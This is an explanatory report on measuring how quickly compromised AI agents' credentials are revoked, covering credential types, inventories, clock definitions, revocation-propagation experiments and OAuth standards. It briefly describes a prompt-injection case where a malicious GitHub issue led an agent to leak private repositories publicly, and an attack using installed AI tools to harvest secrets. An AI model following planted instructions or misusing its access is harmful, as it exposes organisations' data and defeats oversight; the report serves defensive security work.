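# Time-to-revoke metrics for AI agents and the inventories they depend on

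## AI agents, their credentials and what it means to revoke them

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools and other systems. A chatbot that answers a question about an order only produces text, whereas an agent can look up the order, change the delivery address and email the customer. The agent needs a credential for each system it uses. A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a key, token, password or certificate. If an attacker steals the agent's credentials, or manipulates the agent into misusing them, the organisation has to revoke them, which means ending their validity before they would expire. The damage depends partly on how long revocation takes.

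Some basic questions are still open. In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and what could limit the harm once an attacker has manipulated an agent.

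### How an agent reaches other systems

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which agents work. It was a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes Internet standards. In the loop, a user or another program gives the agent a request. The agent passes it to a language model with other context, including descriptions of the available tools. The model's output selects a tool, the agent calls it, and the result goes back to the model as new context. This repeats until the model or the agent's own logic ends the task. By September 2026, a working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor.

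The model in this loop only writes text. The software around it makes the call and presents the credential. Kasselman and colleagues recommend keeping this separation because, if the model could read the credentials, an attacker could manipulate it into disclosing them.

Often another system holds the credential that a security team needs to revoke, and the agent may never have held it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for finding and calling external tools and data sources. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that the agent authenticates to an MCP server, which then has to authenticate separately to the service behind it, such as Salesforce or GitHub, often through a custom arrangement. Some designers separate the agent from its credentials on purpose. *Rethinking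 Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which a custodian keeps the service credentials, checks each request against the permission granted, and performs the operation itself. A gateway, which accepts or refuses each call from an agent to a tool, can do something similar by swapping the agent's token for the plain key that an older service expects.

Agents can also start other agents. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance on agentic AI with US and international partners. TechInformed's coverage of the guidance mentions systems that create sub-agents to carry out subtasks without continuous human involvement. A sub-agent works with part of its parent's authority, usually through its own credential.

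### The kinds of credential

An API key is a string of characters that a service issues and a program sends with each request. Engineers call it a bearer credential because anyone who has the key can use it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note in the research review of *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the receiving service cannot tell the intended agent from an intruder with a copy. Many API keys have no expiry date, and Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an "antipattern" for agents, in part because they are hard to rotate.

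OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access without giving it a password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, describes the practice it was meant to replace, in which users gave their passwords to outside applications. A user could then cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others. Under OAuth, an issuer (an "authorization server" in the standard) gives the application an access token, a credential with a defined scope and lifetime. The application shows this token to the system that holds the data. It may also receive a refresh token, which it sends only to the issuer to get a new access token when the old one expires. A person can approve an agent once, and the agent can keep renewing its access for weeks with nobody present.

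Some access tokens are reference numbers, and the receiving system checks with the issuer what each one stands for and whether it is still active. Others are self-contained, usually in the JSON Web Token format, and include their permissions and expiry time under the issuer's digital signature. The receiving system can check that signature quickly without contacting the issuer, so a self-contained token can keep working after the issuer has revoked it.

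A cloud session is a set of temporary credentials that a cloud provider issues when a program takes on a role, such as one that lets it read a particular storage area. The credentials normally expire within hours.

A certificate ties an identity to a cryptographic key pair. The agent shows the certificate and proves that it controls the matching private key, so a thief can't use a copied certificate without that key. Tokens can have the same protection. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a method called DPoP that binds an access token to a key held by the client, so a stolen token is useless without the key. DPoP doesn't stop an agent from misusing a key it still holds.

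A service account is strictly a non-human identity, an account used by software rather than a person, although people often list it among credentials. Its credentials are the keys and tokens attached to it, and one account may have several. Surapani and colleagues contrast the programs that usually use such accounts, which are stable and work on predefined resources, with agents, which choose their tools as they run. It is harder to predict how an agent will use the account's permissions.

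An agent may also use a borrowed login, acting as a person with that person's password or signed-in browser. South observes that agents often act indistinguishably from their users and that logs record the two alike. Cutting off the agent then locks out the employee too, which is roughly the problem Hardt described in 2012.

### A support agent and its credentials

A company might run a customer-support agent that reads incoming tickets, looks up customers in a database, fetches attachments from cloud storage and drafts replies using a model hosted by an outside provider. The agent might also have started two sub-agents this morning to work through a backlog.

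| Credential | Holder | What it gives access to | When it lapses if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth access token | Support agent | Customer database | After one hour |
| Refresh token | Support agent | New access tokens for the database | Set by the issuer, usually far later |
| Cloud storage key | Support agent | Stored files | Never |
| API key | Support agent | The model provider's service | Usually never |
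| Two access tokens | One per sub-agent | Whatever each subtask needs | After one hour |

That makes six credentials. The database's issuer, the cloud provider and the model provider each keep their own records, and none has a record of all six.

### Two ways to compromise an agent

An attacker can steal an agent's credentials. The Hacker News (2025) reported that attackers who had breached the sales-software company Salesloft took OAuth and refresh tokens belonging to its AI chat agent, Drift, in August 2025. From 8 August to at least 18 August they used the tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers, without needing anything more from the chat agent. Google's researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. According to CyberScoop, the attackers automated the copying with a Python tool and were looking mainly for further credentials, including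 Amazon Web Services keys.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used an agentic framework called ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, the long-lived passwords that applications use to identify themselves to an issuer. The attackers' agents then signed in as those applications and acted inside the victims' systems.

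The other way is to redirect the agent's behaviour without taking its credentials, most often by prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. One of the incidents collected in *Agent Authenticator* began with a malicious issue, a kind of bug report, in a public GitHub repository. An agent read it, went into private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. The attacker didn't need to steal a token because the agent already had the necessary access. Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted content borrowing the authority of the human user. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, add that theft and injection can both happen without any change to the underlying model, so inspecting the model would reveal neither.

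Stolen credentials and a redirected agent call for different repairs. After a theft, the agent may still be working correctly, and shutting it down doesn't stop the thief, who can use the copied credentials from any machine. After a redirection, the agent still holds its own credentials, so a new key would go to the same misbehaving agent. Cutting off access works in both cases because the database then refuses the request no matter who sends it.

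Revocation also works when nobody knows yet why an agent is misbehaving. In Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a fictional exercise for incident teams, a support agent starts editing the records of customers that its ticket never mentioned. The cause could be a software fault, an outsider with the agent's key or a cleverly worded ticket, and the team has to act before it finds out which. Real attacks can also combine misuse of AI tools with credential theft. In the 2025 "s1ngularity" attack, also among the incidents in *Agent Authenticator*, malicious software packages used AI tools already installed on developers' machines to search for secrets, and the attack collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines.

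In both cases, revocation does not recover copied data or remove the planted instructions. If the company gives the support agent new credentials while the malicious ticket is still in the queue, the agent can follow those instructions again.

### Revoking, rotating, disabling, expiring, stopping

People use these words loosely during an incident, and the differences decide what an attacker has left.

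Revoking ends one credential's validity early. If the company revokes only the support agent's database token, the agent can immediately use its refresh token to get another, and the storage key still works.

Rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one and disabling the old one. If a team issues a new storage key on Monday but doesn't disable the old one until Friday, someone who stole the old key can use it for four more days. Kasselman and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include the automatic renewal of short-lived credentials before they expire. Such renewal is good routine practice, but an agent can keep renewing its credentials while an attacker still has access.

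Disabling an account acts on the identity behind the credentials. It normally prevents new sign-ins and new tokens, though a self-contained token signed earlier may work until it expires. South argues that when an agent's identity is under suspicion, revoking its current credentials is not enough, and the organisation should delete the identity and pass the deletion on to every connected system. Surapani and colleagues are more wary of deletion and propose four states for an agent (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that revocation does not erase records that investigators will want. The two positions are compatible if the organisation removes all the agent's permissions and keeps its history. Early in an incident, suspension looks safer, if only because it is easy to reverse after a false alarm.

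Letting a token expire requires no action, and Kasselman and colleagues present short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. This is reasonable for the sub-agents' tokens if an hour of exposure is tolerable. It does not work for the parent agent, because its refresh token keeps producing new access tokens and its storage key has no expiry date.

Stopping the agent's process can be the fastest way to interrupt a redirected agent, but it leaves the credentials valid, so anyone who has stolen a copy can still use them. Sub-agents that run as separate processes may also continue.

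The response to the Drift theft combined several of these measures. According to the security company Wiz, Google revoked the affected tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace, while Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens and removed the application from Salesforce's marketplace. Customers were advised to revoke and rotate the credentials of every outside application connected to Drift, so they first had to know which applications those were.

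### The AI system inventory

An AI system inventory is an organisation's maintained record of the AI systems and agents it runs. NIST's playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework defines it as "an organized database of artifacts relating to an AI system or model", and suggests that it include incident response plans and the names and contact details of the people involved. The playbook is written mainly with models in mind, with sample questions such as "when was this model last refreshed?", and it does not suggest including credentials.

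Suppose the customer database raises an alert about one of the support agent's tokens. The alert identifies the token and perhaps the application behind it, but not the storage key or the model provider's key, which other companies issued, and possibly not the sub-agents. The incident responder needs a record that links the token to the agent, and the agent to its other five credentials and its owner, the named person or team who is responsible for the agent and can approve cutting it off.

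If an agent has no record, a responder may be unable to trace a key to it. Surapani and colleagues use the term "shadow agents" for agents that an organisation has not registered and does not govern. Many of them run on shared keys or on keys embedded in someone's local setup, and the systems they call may see only a generic key. In that case, the responder can still revoke the key, but without knowing which agent was using it, what else that agent can reach, or which other programs will stop working.

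## Defining time-to-revoke: when the clock starts and stops

Time-to-revoke is the time from discovering that a credential is exposed to the moment it no longer gives access anywhere. Organisations can interpret both the start and the end differently. They might date the discovery from when a tool raises an alert, or from when somebody reads it an hour later. They might also stop the clock when the issuer cancels the credential, although it may still give access to a database.

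Suppose an attacker copies the support agent's credentials at 09:00. At 13:00 the customer database raises an alert about odd queries. A responder opens the alert at 13:10 and confirms at 13:25 that it is real and the credentials still work. At 13:30 the attacker uses the refresh token to get a new access token that lasts an hour. The agent's owner approves cutting the agent off at 13:45, and by 13:55 every issuer has recorded the revocation. But the new access token is self-contained, so the database accepts it until it expires at 14:30. The revocation took ten minutes if measured from approval to the last issuer's record, 90 minutes from the alert to the token's expiry, or five and a half hours from the theft to the token's expiry.

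### The measures security teams already use

Some established incident response metrics overlap with time-to-revoke. TechTarget's *10 important incident response metrics and how to use them* defines time to detect as the time an organisation needs to realise that an incident requires a response. For the support agent, that is four hours, or four hours and 25 minutes if "realise" means that a person has confirmed the alert. *The 5 most important incident response metrics*, from the security vendor Lumifi, describes time to acknowledge as the time between a tool's detection and a practitioner's acknowledgement, which is ten minutes here. This metric can help show whether a team is overloaded, but the credentials still work after the alert is acknowledged.

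Time to contain comes closer. TechTarget defines it as the time until an active attack can do no further harm, and calculates it by adding the times to detect, identify and respond. For the support agent, that is five and a half hours. Others start the clock only once the breach has been identified. The 602 breached organisations in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. So a "time to contain" may or may not include the months before anyone noticed the breach. A team can also contain an attack without revoking anything, for example by blocking the attacker's network address, which leaves the stolen key working from any other address.

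Time to recover is the time needed to repair what the attack broke. For the support agent, that would mean correcting customer records, deleting any malicious tickets and issuing new credentials. Recovery can be slow even when revocation is very fast, and the reverse can also happen.

Identity teams have their own measure for people who leave. *Revocation Latency*, a glossary entry from NHI Management Group, which publishes guidance on non-human identities, defines the term as the time from a decision to remove access until the access is gone. It applies to job changes, departures and the end of contracts. Starting at the decision makes sense for a leaver, since nobody is attacking and the decision comes first. For the support agent, this measure gives 45 minutes and leaves out everything that happened before the owner approved the revocation. The group's *Revoke Velocity* entry defines a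 narrower measure, the time from the decision to a verified change in the systems of record. That gives ten minutes, but the thief still has access for another 35 minutes.

### Fourrier's case for a separate measure

Eric Fourrier argued for tracking time-to-revoke separately in a May 2026 article contributed to The Hacker News. He is the chief executive of GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding and handling leaked credentials, so he has a commercial interest in company boards watching this number.

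Fourrier wrote in response to alarm among security teams over the ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to find software flaws. He accepts that attackers now exploit flaws much faster, citing an industry briefing in which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation falls from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026. But he argues that the damage from breaches has not grown in proportion, because a flaw only gets the attacker in, and credentials then determine how far the attacker can move and how long they can stay. The briefing, which more than 250 security chiefs had reviewed, recommends rotating secrets, governing non-human identities and planting decoy credentials, but Fourrier objects that it includes no measure that ties these together. He proposes time-to-revoke, reported to the board alongside the times to detect and respond.

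One of his examples fits the proposal badly. In the 2024 attacks on customers of the data company Snowflake, some of the stolen passwords had not been changed for up to four years. That is a good argument for rotation, but a clock that starts at discovery would not have started until someone knew the passwords had leaked.

His argument for separating revocation from general response times is stronger, and it doesn't depend on who makes it. GitGuardian's follow-up, *How to measure time to revoke*, explains that time to remediate depends on what an organisation counts as resolved, which may be a closed ticket or a cleaned-up file. A developer can delete a leaked key from a repository within minutes, but the key will still work. Revoking a key is also harder than finding it, according to Fourrier. The person who leaked it often doesn't own the account behind it, and teams delay revoking it because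 they don't know what else will break.

The follow-up also defines time to revoke as the time at which the organisation confirmed that the credential no longer works, minus the time at which it confirmed that the credential did work. In the example, that is 65 minutes at best. This leaves out the 25 minutes between the alert and the check, and would also leave out a two-day delay. GitGuardian does recommend recording when each case was detected, validated, assigned to an owner and invalidated, so anyone who keeps all four times can add the missing interval back.

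NHI Management Group's definition of time to revoke starts the clock at "discovering" an exposure in one sentence and at "verified exposure" in a later one, which are 25 minutes apart in the example. It is stricter about the stop, which comes only when access has ended everywhere the credential could work, including build systems, caches and outside services that hold a copy. In *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1* (2026), Palo Alto Networks, another seller of identity products, recommends measuring the mean time to revoke agent credentials but doesn't say when the clock starts or stops.

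### Five parts of the exposure window

The exposure window is the time a compromised credential works, including the time before anyone notices. A team can shorten it more easily after dividing it into stages. For the support agent, detection took 240 minutes, triage 25, the decision 20, execution 10 and propagation 35, for a total of 330 minutes.

Detection time runs from the theft of a credential to the alert. If an attacker redirects an agent with a malicious ticket instead, it starts when the agent reads the ticket, even though no credential has left the company. Teams usually have to reconstruct the start time from logs afterwards, and copying a static key may not leave a log entry. Many exposure windows are therefore estimates, and some have no known start.

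Triage establishes whether the alert is true and which agent caused it. Tuhin Banerjee, in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Rethinking Authorization for the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), proposes measuring a "mean time to understand", the time a system needs to work out an agent's intent, plan, tools and data paths. Banerjee's target is to do this within 300 milliseconds in 95 per cent of cases, before the system authorises a request. That is a design goal for software that most organisations don't have. When a person has to work out the same things from logs, it takes up much of triage.

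The decision belongs to whoever can accept the consequences of stopping the agent. Execution means issuing the revocation commands, in this case for six credentials with several issuers, and it ends when the last issuer has recorded its part. Propagation lasts until the last system that accepts the credential starts refusing it. Laboratory figures often cover propagation alone. For example, the 5.2-second maximum in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) runs from the issuer's record to complete refusal at a checkpoint that polled for updates every five seconds. It doesn't include time for anyone to read an alert or find an owner.

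Timing each stage is an old idea in incident response. In an undated document on NIST's website, the security company Mandiant recommends it for finding bottlenecks and deciding where to spend money. In the example, a tool that carried out revocations instantly would not shorten the window, because the token the thief obtained at 13:30 would still work until 14:30. Five-minute access tokens would shorten it by about 30 minutes, because the thief's last token would expire by 14:00. An alert one hour earlier would shorten it by about 60 minutes if the thief was renewing the token every hour.

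The parts can come in a different order. A company might let the database suspend any agent that triggers a serious alert and ask the owner afterwards. Triage and decision would still happen, but they would no longer add to the window.

### How the choice of start and stop changes the figure

| Clock starts at | Stops when every issuer has recorded the revocation (13:55) | Stops when the last system refuses the credential (14:30) |
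|---|---|---|
| Theft (09:00) | 295 minutes | 330 minutes |
| Alert (13:00) | 55 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Confirmation (13:25) | 30 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Decision (13:45) | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |

Starting the clock at the theft gives the figure most relevant to the damage, but often nobody can determine it. Starting at the decision to revoke measures only the revocation system, which is what an engineer comparing two systems wants. That figure would be misleading in a report to a board, because a company could take a week to decide and still record ten minutes.

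Starting the clock at confirmation has a different problem, which is that a team can leave alerts unread without worsening its result. The safest rule is to start at the first alert or outside warning that later proved correct, whether or not anyone had read it. If a researcher emails the company on Friday evening and the security team opens the message on Monday, the clock starts on Friday.

Even this start leaves out the time before the theft is discovered. A company that takes three months to discover a stolen key and then revokes it in five minutes has an excellent time-to-revoke. Reports should therefore give the detection time alongside time-to-revoke and note the cases where nobody could establish the detection time.

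### From the issuer's record to the last effect

The stop is harder to pin down when an agent reaches its tools through several gateways that each remember what the agent may do. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the path of a revocation into six stages:

- **C0, issuer committed:** the issuer records the revocation.
- **C1, queued:** the sending system stores a signed notice for delivery.
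- **C2, transport acknowledged:** the other side confirms that the notice has arrived.
- **C3, persisted:** a receiver, which relays notices to a group of gateways, verifies the notice and stores it.
- **C4, gateway enforced:** every gateway in the group has begun refusing the agent and has sent back a receipt with the time.
- **C5, effect prevented:** no forbidden action takes effect through any of the gateways during a fixed observation period.

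Under their definition, a revocation is complete when C0 holds, C4 holds at every gateway, and C5 holds at every gateway for the whole period. C1 to C3 show progress but do not prove that the revocation is complete.

To see what happens between C3 and C4, they built a test on 16 cloud servers. Eight ran gateways, and the other eight ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server that acted as the issuer), Keycloak's database, two receivers, a file service, a database for the agents' tools, a program that sent the calls and a program that caused the fault. Each receiver served four gateways. The test used 225 tool calls, and each call that got through would create a file or add a database row.

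The fault was a single firewall rule on one receiver that blocked only its messages to its own four gateways. Keycloak sent the revocation, and the receiver acknowledged and stored it. Its gateways never received it, so they let through all 112 calls that reached them, and every call took effect. The other four gateways refused the remaining 113. Liu and colleagues counted the files and rows themselves instead of relying on the gateways' reports. They ran 30 rounds, then rebuilt the whole setup and ran another 30, with identical results. No call got through in any round when the relay worked normally, or after they removed the firewall rule.

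Half the calls succeeded after a revocation that the issuer's side would have shown as delivered. That proportion follows from the layout, in which the cut-off receiver served four of the eight gateways, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it as an incident rate. The test does show that, in real software with everything else still working, the failure can't be seen from the sending end.

They got the same 112 of 225 with different enforcement software, Open Policy Agent, on a single machine. A further test used an unmodified live agent from a public benchmark, running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. The researchers revoked the agent's access after its first tool call. Where the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls across 17 runs, none of which succeeded. Where the notice was stored but not enforced, it made 344 more calls, 145 of which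 changed a file or a database. The agent passed the benchmark's own check in only 4 of 60 runs, and a current model would probably have got more done in the same time.

### Why delivery records cannot prove completion

Liu and colleagues also prove that even a careful reading of the delivery records can't reliably establish whether a revocation is complete. Two revocations can have identical records up to C3, with the issuer having recorded both, the notices sent, and the receivers having acknowledged and stored them. In one case, every gateway then installs the refusal. In the other, one link fails and a forbidden call goes through. A detector that sees only C0 to C3 has the same input both times, so it must produce the same result. A result of "complete" would be wrong for the case with the broken link, while any other result would fail to certify the revocation that was complete.

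There are two ways to address this. One is to collect receipts from the gateways and observe what took effect. The other is to rely on a guarantee about the gateways' behavior. If each gateway refuses all calls unless it has received a message from the issuer within the last minute, then a minute after C0 no gateway will accept the old permission, even if no receipts arrive. The drawback is that a network fault also stops legitimate agents. Token expiry offers a weaker form of the same guarantee. An hour after the issuer stops renewing the support agent's one-hour tokens, the database will refuse them all, as long as it checks the expiry time.

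The paper compares three rules for declaring a revocation complete, using eight scenarios in which only one revocation was actually complete. Treating C3 as completion produced seven false declarations. Waiting for every gateway's receipt, C4, still produced five, because in those cases the observation period was open, evidence about effects was missing, or a forbidden action had taken effect. The full rule made no mistakes. Since the same people wrote the scenarios, the expected answers and the rule, the comparison illustrates their definitions more than it tests them.

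The larger experiments were also limited to one cloud region, one kind of fault, and a Keycloak notification feature that is still experimental, and the researchers wrote the receivers and gateways themselves. The paper doesn't report how often a relay fails like this in practice. The completion rule also covers only gateways listed in advance. The support agent's cloud storage key may not pass through a gateway, in which case a revocation could satisfy every stage from C0 to C5 while the key still opens the files.

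The natural time to stop the clock is when the last system began to refuse access, which is the latest time on any C4 receipt. C5 checks that time. If the company watches the support agent's systems for an hour after 14:30 and sees no forbidden action take effect, it knows at 15:30 that the revocation ended at 14:30. If a forbidden action does take effect at 14:50, the stop moves to 14:50 or later, whatever the receipts show. Similarly, in the monitor that Liu and colleagues built, a late receipt does not clear a violation already recorded. GitGuardian's formula instead stops at the time of confirmation, so a slow check lengthens the figure even if the credential stopped working earlier, though overstating the time is safer than understating it.

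### Evidence that the control was delivered

*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026), a draft Internet standard, covers the records an organisation would need to measure time-to-revoke. It applies to any instruction meant to restrain an agent, including instructions to stop, suspend or revoke. The draft is informational only, was written by one independent researcher, and has no independent implementation so far.

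Abak's starting point is close to that of Liu and colleagues. A record of a decision to revoke does not show that the instruction was sent. Likewise, sending does not prove receipt, receipt does not prove enforcement, and enforcement does not prove an observed effect. The draft requires a separate record for each of these stages and one result for each system that was supposed to receive the instruction, so a receipt from one gateway cannot stand in for another's. Each system's enforcement result is "applied", "refused", "no effect" or "unknown". A missing answer may never count as "applied". It also may not count as proof of failure, because the gateway may have acted and the reply may have been lost.

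The most useful rule for time-to-revoke is that the organisation must fix the list of target systems before it looks at the replies, and the confirmed, failed and unconfirmed results must add up to the length of that list. Otherwise a gateway that never answered can drop out of the total. Abak also covers instructions with no targets. If the company's records list no gateways for an agent, a poorly written program would report complete success. The draft requires such an instruction to stay in the report, along with the reason its list was empty. Even a complete set of confirmations covers only the systems on the list, so the claim that the list includes every route needs separate evidence.

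A delay measured from one company's clock to another's is only as accurate as the agreement between the clocks, and Abak requires anyone who reports such a delay to state what supports it. In the 16-server test, the clocks agreed to within ten milliseconds. An error of a few seconds is harmless for an incident that lasts 90 minutes, but not for a claim of revocation in five seconds.

Some actions are already under way when the refusal takes effect. Under Abak's rule, a later revocation doesn't change what happened before it, so an operation that had already reached the outside provider needs its own follow-up. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, make the related point that the signals responders tend to rely on don't prove that the old authority is finished. Revoking a token shows that the issuer no longer accepts it, but not whether other credentials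 derived from it still work, and the end of a process shows only that one process ended. They therefore allow three verdicts: the old authority is finished, it is still live somewhere, or its status can't be determined. An undetermined case never becomes finished just because a timer runs out. A time-to-revoke record could use the same three verdicts, and undetermined cases should stay open.

### Averages and open cases

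Suppose a company discovered ten exposed credentials, all at least 30 days ago. It has revoked eight of them. Seven of those revocations took 4, 6, 9, 15, 20, 40 and 90 minutes, and the eighth took two days. The company has not yet revoked the other two credentials.

The mean of the eight completed cases is 383 minutes, or about six and a half hours, but none of them took close to that time. Seven took 90 minutes or less, with a mean of 26 minutes, and the eighth took two days. The overall mean is also far too low because it leaves out the two worst cases, which are still open. If both had ended on day 30, the mean of all ten would be more than six days, and the true figure grows for as long as they stay open.

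Leaving out open cases also rewards teams for not revoking old credentials. If the team finally revokes one of the two old credentials on day 31, the mean of the completed cases rises from 383 minutes to about 5,300. The mean would have stayed at 383 minutes if the team had done nothing, even though revoking the credential made the company safer.

*What is the lifespan of a vulnerability*, an analysis by the security company Tenable, also left out software flaws that organisations never fixed, on the grounds that they could skew the results. That may be reasonable for some purposes, but the cases that never end matter most when measuring how long a danger lasts.

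The median is more reliable. When the ten cases are sorted by duration, the fifth and sixth took 20 and 40 minutes, so the median is 30 minutes. The two open cases don't prevent this calculation because they are certain to end up among the longest. Leaving them out would lower the median to 17.5 minutes. The share of cases finished within an hour, six of ten, is also safe to report.

The 90th percentile is the time within which nine out of ten cases finish. GitGuardian recommends it because the slow cases are often the dangerous ones, with no clear owner or with many systems depending on them. Here it is still unknown because only eight cases have finished, so the company can report only "more than 30 days". A dashboard that drops open cases would probably show something close to two days. The statistics company Minitab's page on the *Kaplan-Meier estimation method* gives a similar example,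 in which 37 of 50 products on test had failed. That is just under three quarters, so the software leaves the 75th percentile blank.

A survival curve shows the share of cases still open at each moment after discovery, and it can include open cases without assuming when they will end. For the ten credentials, it starts at 100 per cent and falls to 50 per cent at 20 minutes, 40 per cent at 40 minutes, 30 per cent at 90 minutes and 20 per cent at two days. It then stays flat to day 30 because the two forgotten credentials are still open, which no average would show.

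The calculation needs one more step when some cases are recent. Suppose an eleventh credential was found 30 minutes ago and is still open. It has lasted at least 30 minutes, but may or may not last 40. The Kaplan–Meier method counts it for those 30 minutes and then removes it from the calculation. At each revocation time, the method takes the cases under observation just before it and multiplies the curve by the share that stayed open. After 20 minutes, six of the eleven cases remain open, or 55 per cent. At 40 minutes, five cases are still under observation and one of them ends, so the curve falls to four fifths of 55 per cent, or about 44 per cent.

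Security researchers already use such curves for software flaws, which have the same long tail. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* argues that a team can improve its mean by closing the easy cases first while real exposure stays the same. The company, which sells this kind of analysis, prefers the half-life, the time it takes for half of the open cases to close. It found a half-life of about 159 days across more than 500 firms.

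*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports on data that the security company Qualys supplied for Verizon's yearly breach report. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days in 2025, but the share of known exploited flaws still open after 28 days rose from 27 to 35 per cent. Anyone who tracked only the median would have missed that rise, though the two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the nine days run from the flaw's detection and the 28 days from its appearance on a US government list.

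### What to report beside the time

An incident usually involves several credentials, and its time-to-revoke runs until the last one is revoked. If the company revokes five of the support agent's six credentials within ten minutes but overlooks the cloud storage key, the median time per credential is ten minutes at most, yet the thief can still access the files. The report should also give the share of credentials revoked, five of six, and name the one that was missed. This share can be wrong if the inventory is incomplete, because a company that knows of only five credentials will record five out of five.

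It also helps to count what the agent or the thief did after the revocation. The main measure in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) is the maximum number of unauthorised operations possible once the issuer has begun to revoke. Attempted calls, calls let through and actual changes are best counted separately. In the live test by Liu and colleagues, fewer than half of the 344 calls that got through changed anything. A count of zero may also mean that nobody tried. In five of the live runs, the agent stopped before making another call, and the researchers recorded those runs as "no exposure" rather than as successful revocations.

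GitGuardian also suggests figures that help explain a slow time-to-revoke, including the share of exposed credentials with a confirmed owner and the share of cases in which the security team had to follow up with someone manually. Its list doesn't include a measure of the harm revocation can do. A company could achieve a very short time-to-revoke by cutting off every agent at the first unusual query, but this would disrupt service for its customers. When Liu and colleagues compared ways of spreading a revocation, they also counted the legitimate calls each one blocked, and a company could do the same when timing its own revocations.

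## How a revocation reaches the systems an agent uses

When the support agent calls the customer database, the database accepts or refuses the call based on the information it has at that moment, so revoking the agent's token has no effect until that information changes. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, describes revocation as giving the system that checks the token fresher information than the token carries, because "you cannot un-sign bytes that are already in the wild". How long a revocation takes to work depends mainly on whether the receiving system checks its own records, queries the issuer, or relies on the token alone.

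### Keys that the service looks up

An API key is usually a random string that means nothing by itself, so the service has to look it up. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that works this way for agents calling a company's application. The gateway stores only a hash of each key, a scrambled form that doesn't reveal the original. When a call arrives, the gateway can hash its key, find the matching record and check whether an administrator has revoked the key. The specification requires a revocation to take effect immediately at every address the gateway serves. The gateway must also log each resulting refusal with a standard reason code, so a responder can see whether anyone is still trying the key.

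"Immediately" is a realistic requirement there because all outside traffic passes through one gateway. A large cloud provider, by contrast, checks keys on many servers in several regions, and each server may have its own copy of the key records. After an administrator deletes a key, a server with an old copy can keep accepting it, even though the console shows it as gone. A company can measure this delay by deleting a test key and then calling the service every second from more than one region until all the calls fail. One refusal isn't enough, since the next call may reach a server that still has an old copy.

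Static keys are common among agents' tools. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53 per cent relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth. The analysis counted software projects, so the shares of traffic could be quite different. Most of the standards work on revocation concerns OAuth and login sessions, and it does little for a server that accepts a static key.

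### Revoking an OAuth token at the issuer

Under OAuth, one system issues the token and another accepts it, so the two need a way to communicate a revocation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) covers only the request to the issuer. The client, here the support agent's software, sends the issuer the token and its own credentials. The issuer checks that it issued the token to that client and then invalidates the token.

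Issuers that follow the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens. If an issuer supports both, revoking a refresh token should also invalidate the access tokens issued under the same approval. The reverse is optional, so a responder who revokes only the support agent's access token may leave the refresh token working.

Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the procedure for users who log out or uninstall an application, and they state that it is not generally meant as a defence against token theft. It can be hard to use in an incident because the request has to include the token, and the security team may have no copy of the access token that the thief obtained at 13:30. The team would then have to revoke the refresh token and hope that the issuer invalidates the related access tokens, or use the issuer's administrative tools.

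When asked to revoke a token, the issuer returns the same success code whether it has revoked the token or received an invalid one, on the grounds that a client could do nothing useful with an error. A responder who submits a damaged copy of the token would therefore see a success code while the real token still worked. If the issuer replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the client must assume that the token still exists.

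The standard calls for immediate invalidation but acknowledges that a revocation may reach some of the issuer's servers before others. Implementers should keep this delay short, but the standard sets no maximum. It also does not define how the issuer should notify a database that accepts self-contained tokens.

### Asking the issuer on each call

The database can instead check each token with the issuer when it receives one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) defines this exchange, in which the database sends the token and the issuer replies that it is active or inactive. Before replying "active", the issuer has to make every check that applies, including whether the token has expired or been revoked and whether the database is allowed to accept it. An "inactive" reply normally gives no reason, to avoid revealing the issuer's internal state.

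The procedure also works with self-contained tokens if the issuer can interpret them and knows which ones it has revoked. Responders can use it to check a revocation if they can send the query through a system the issuer trusts for this purpose.

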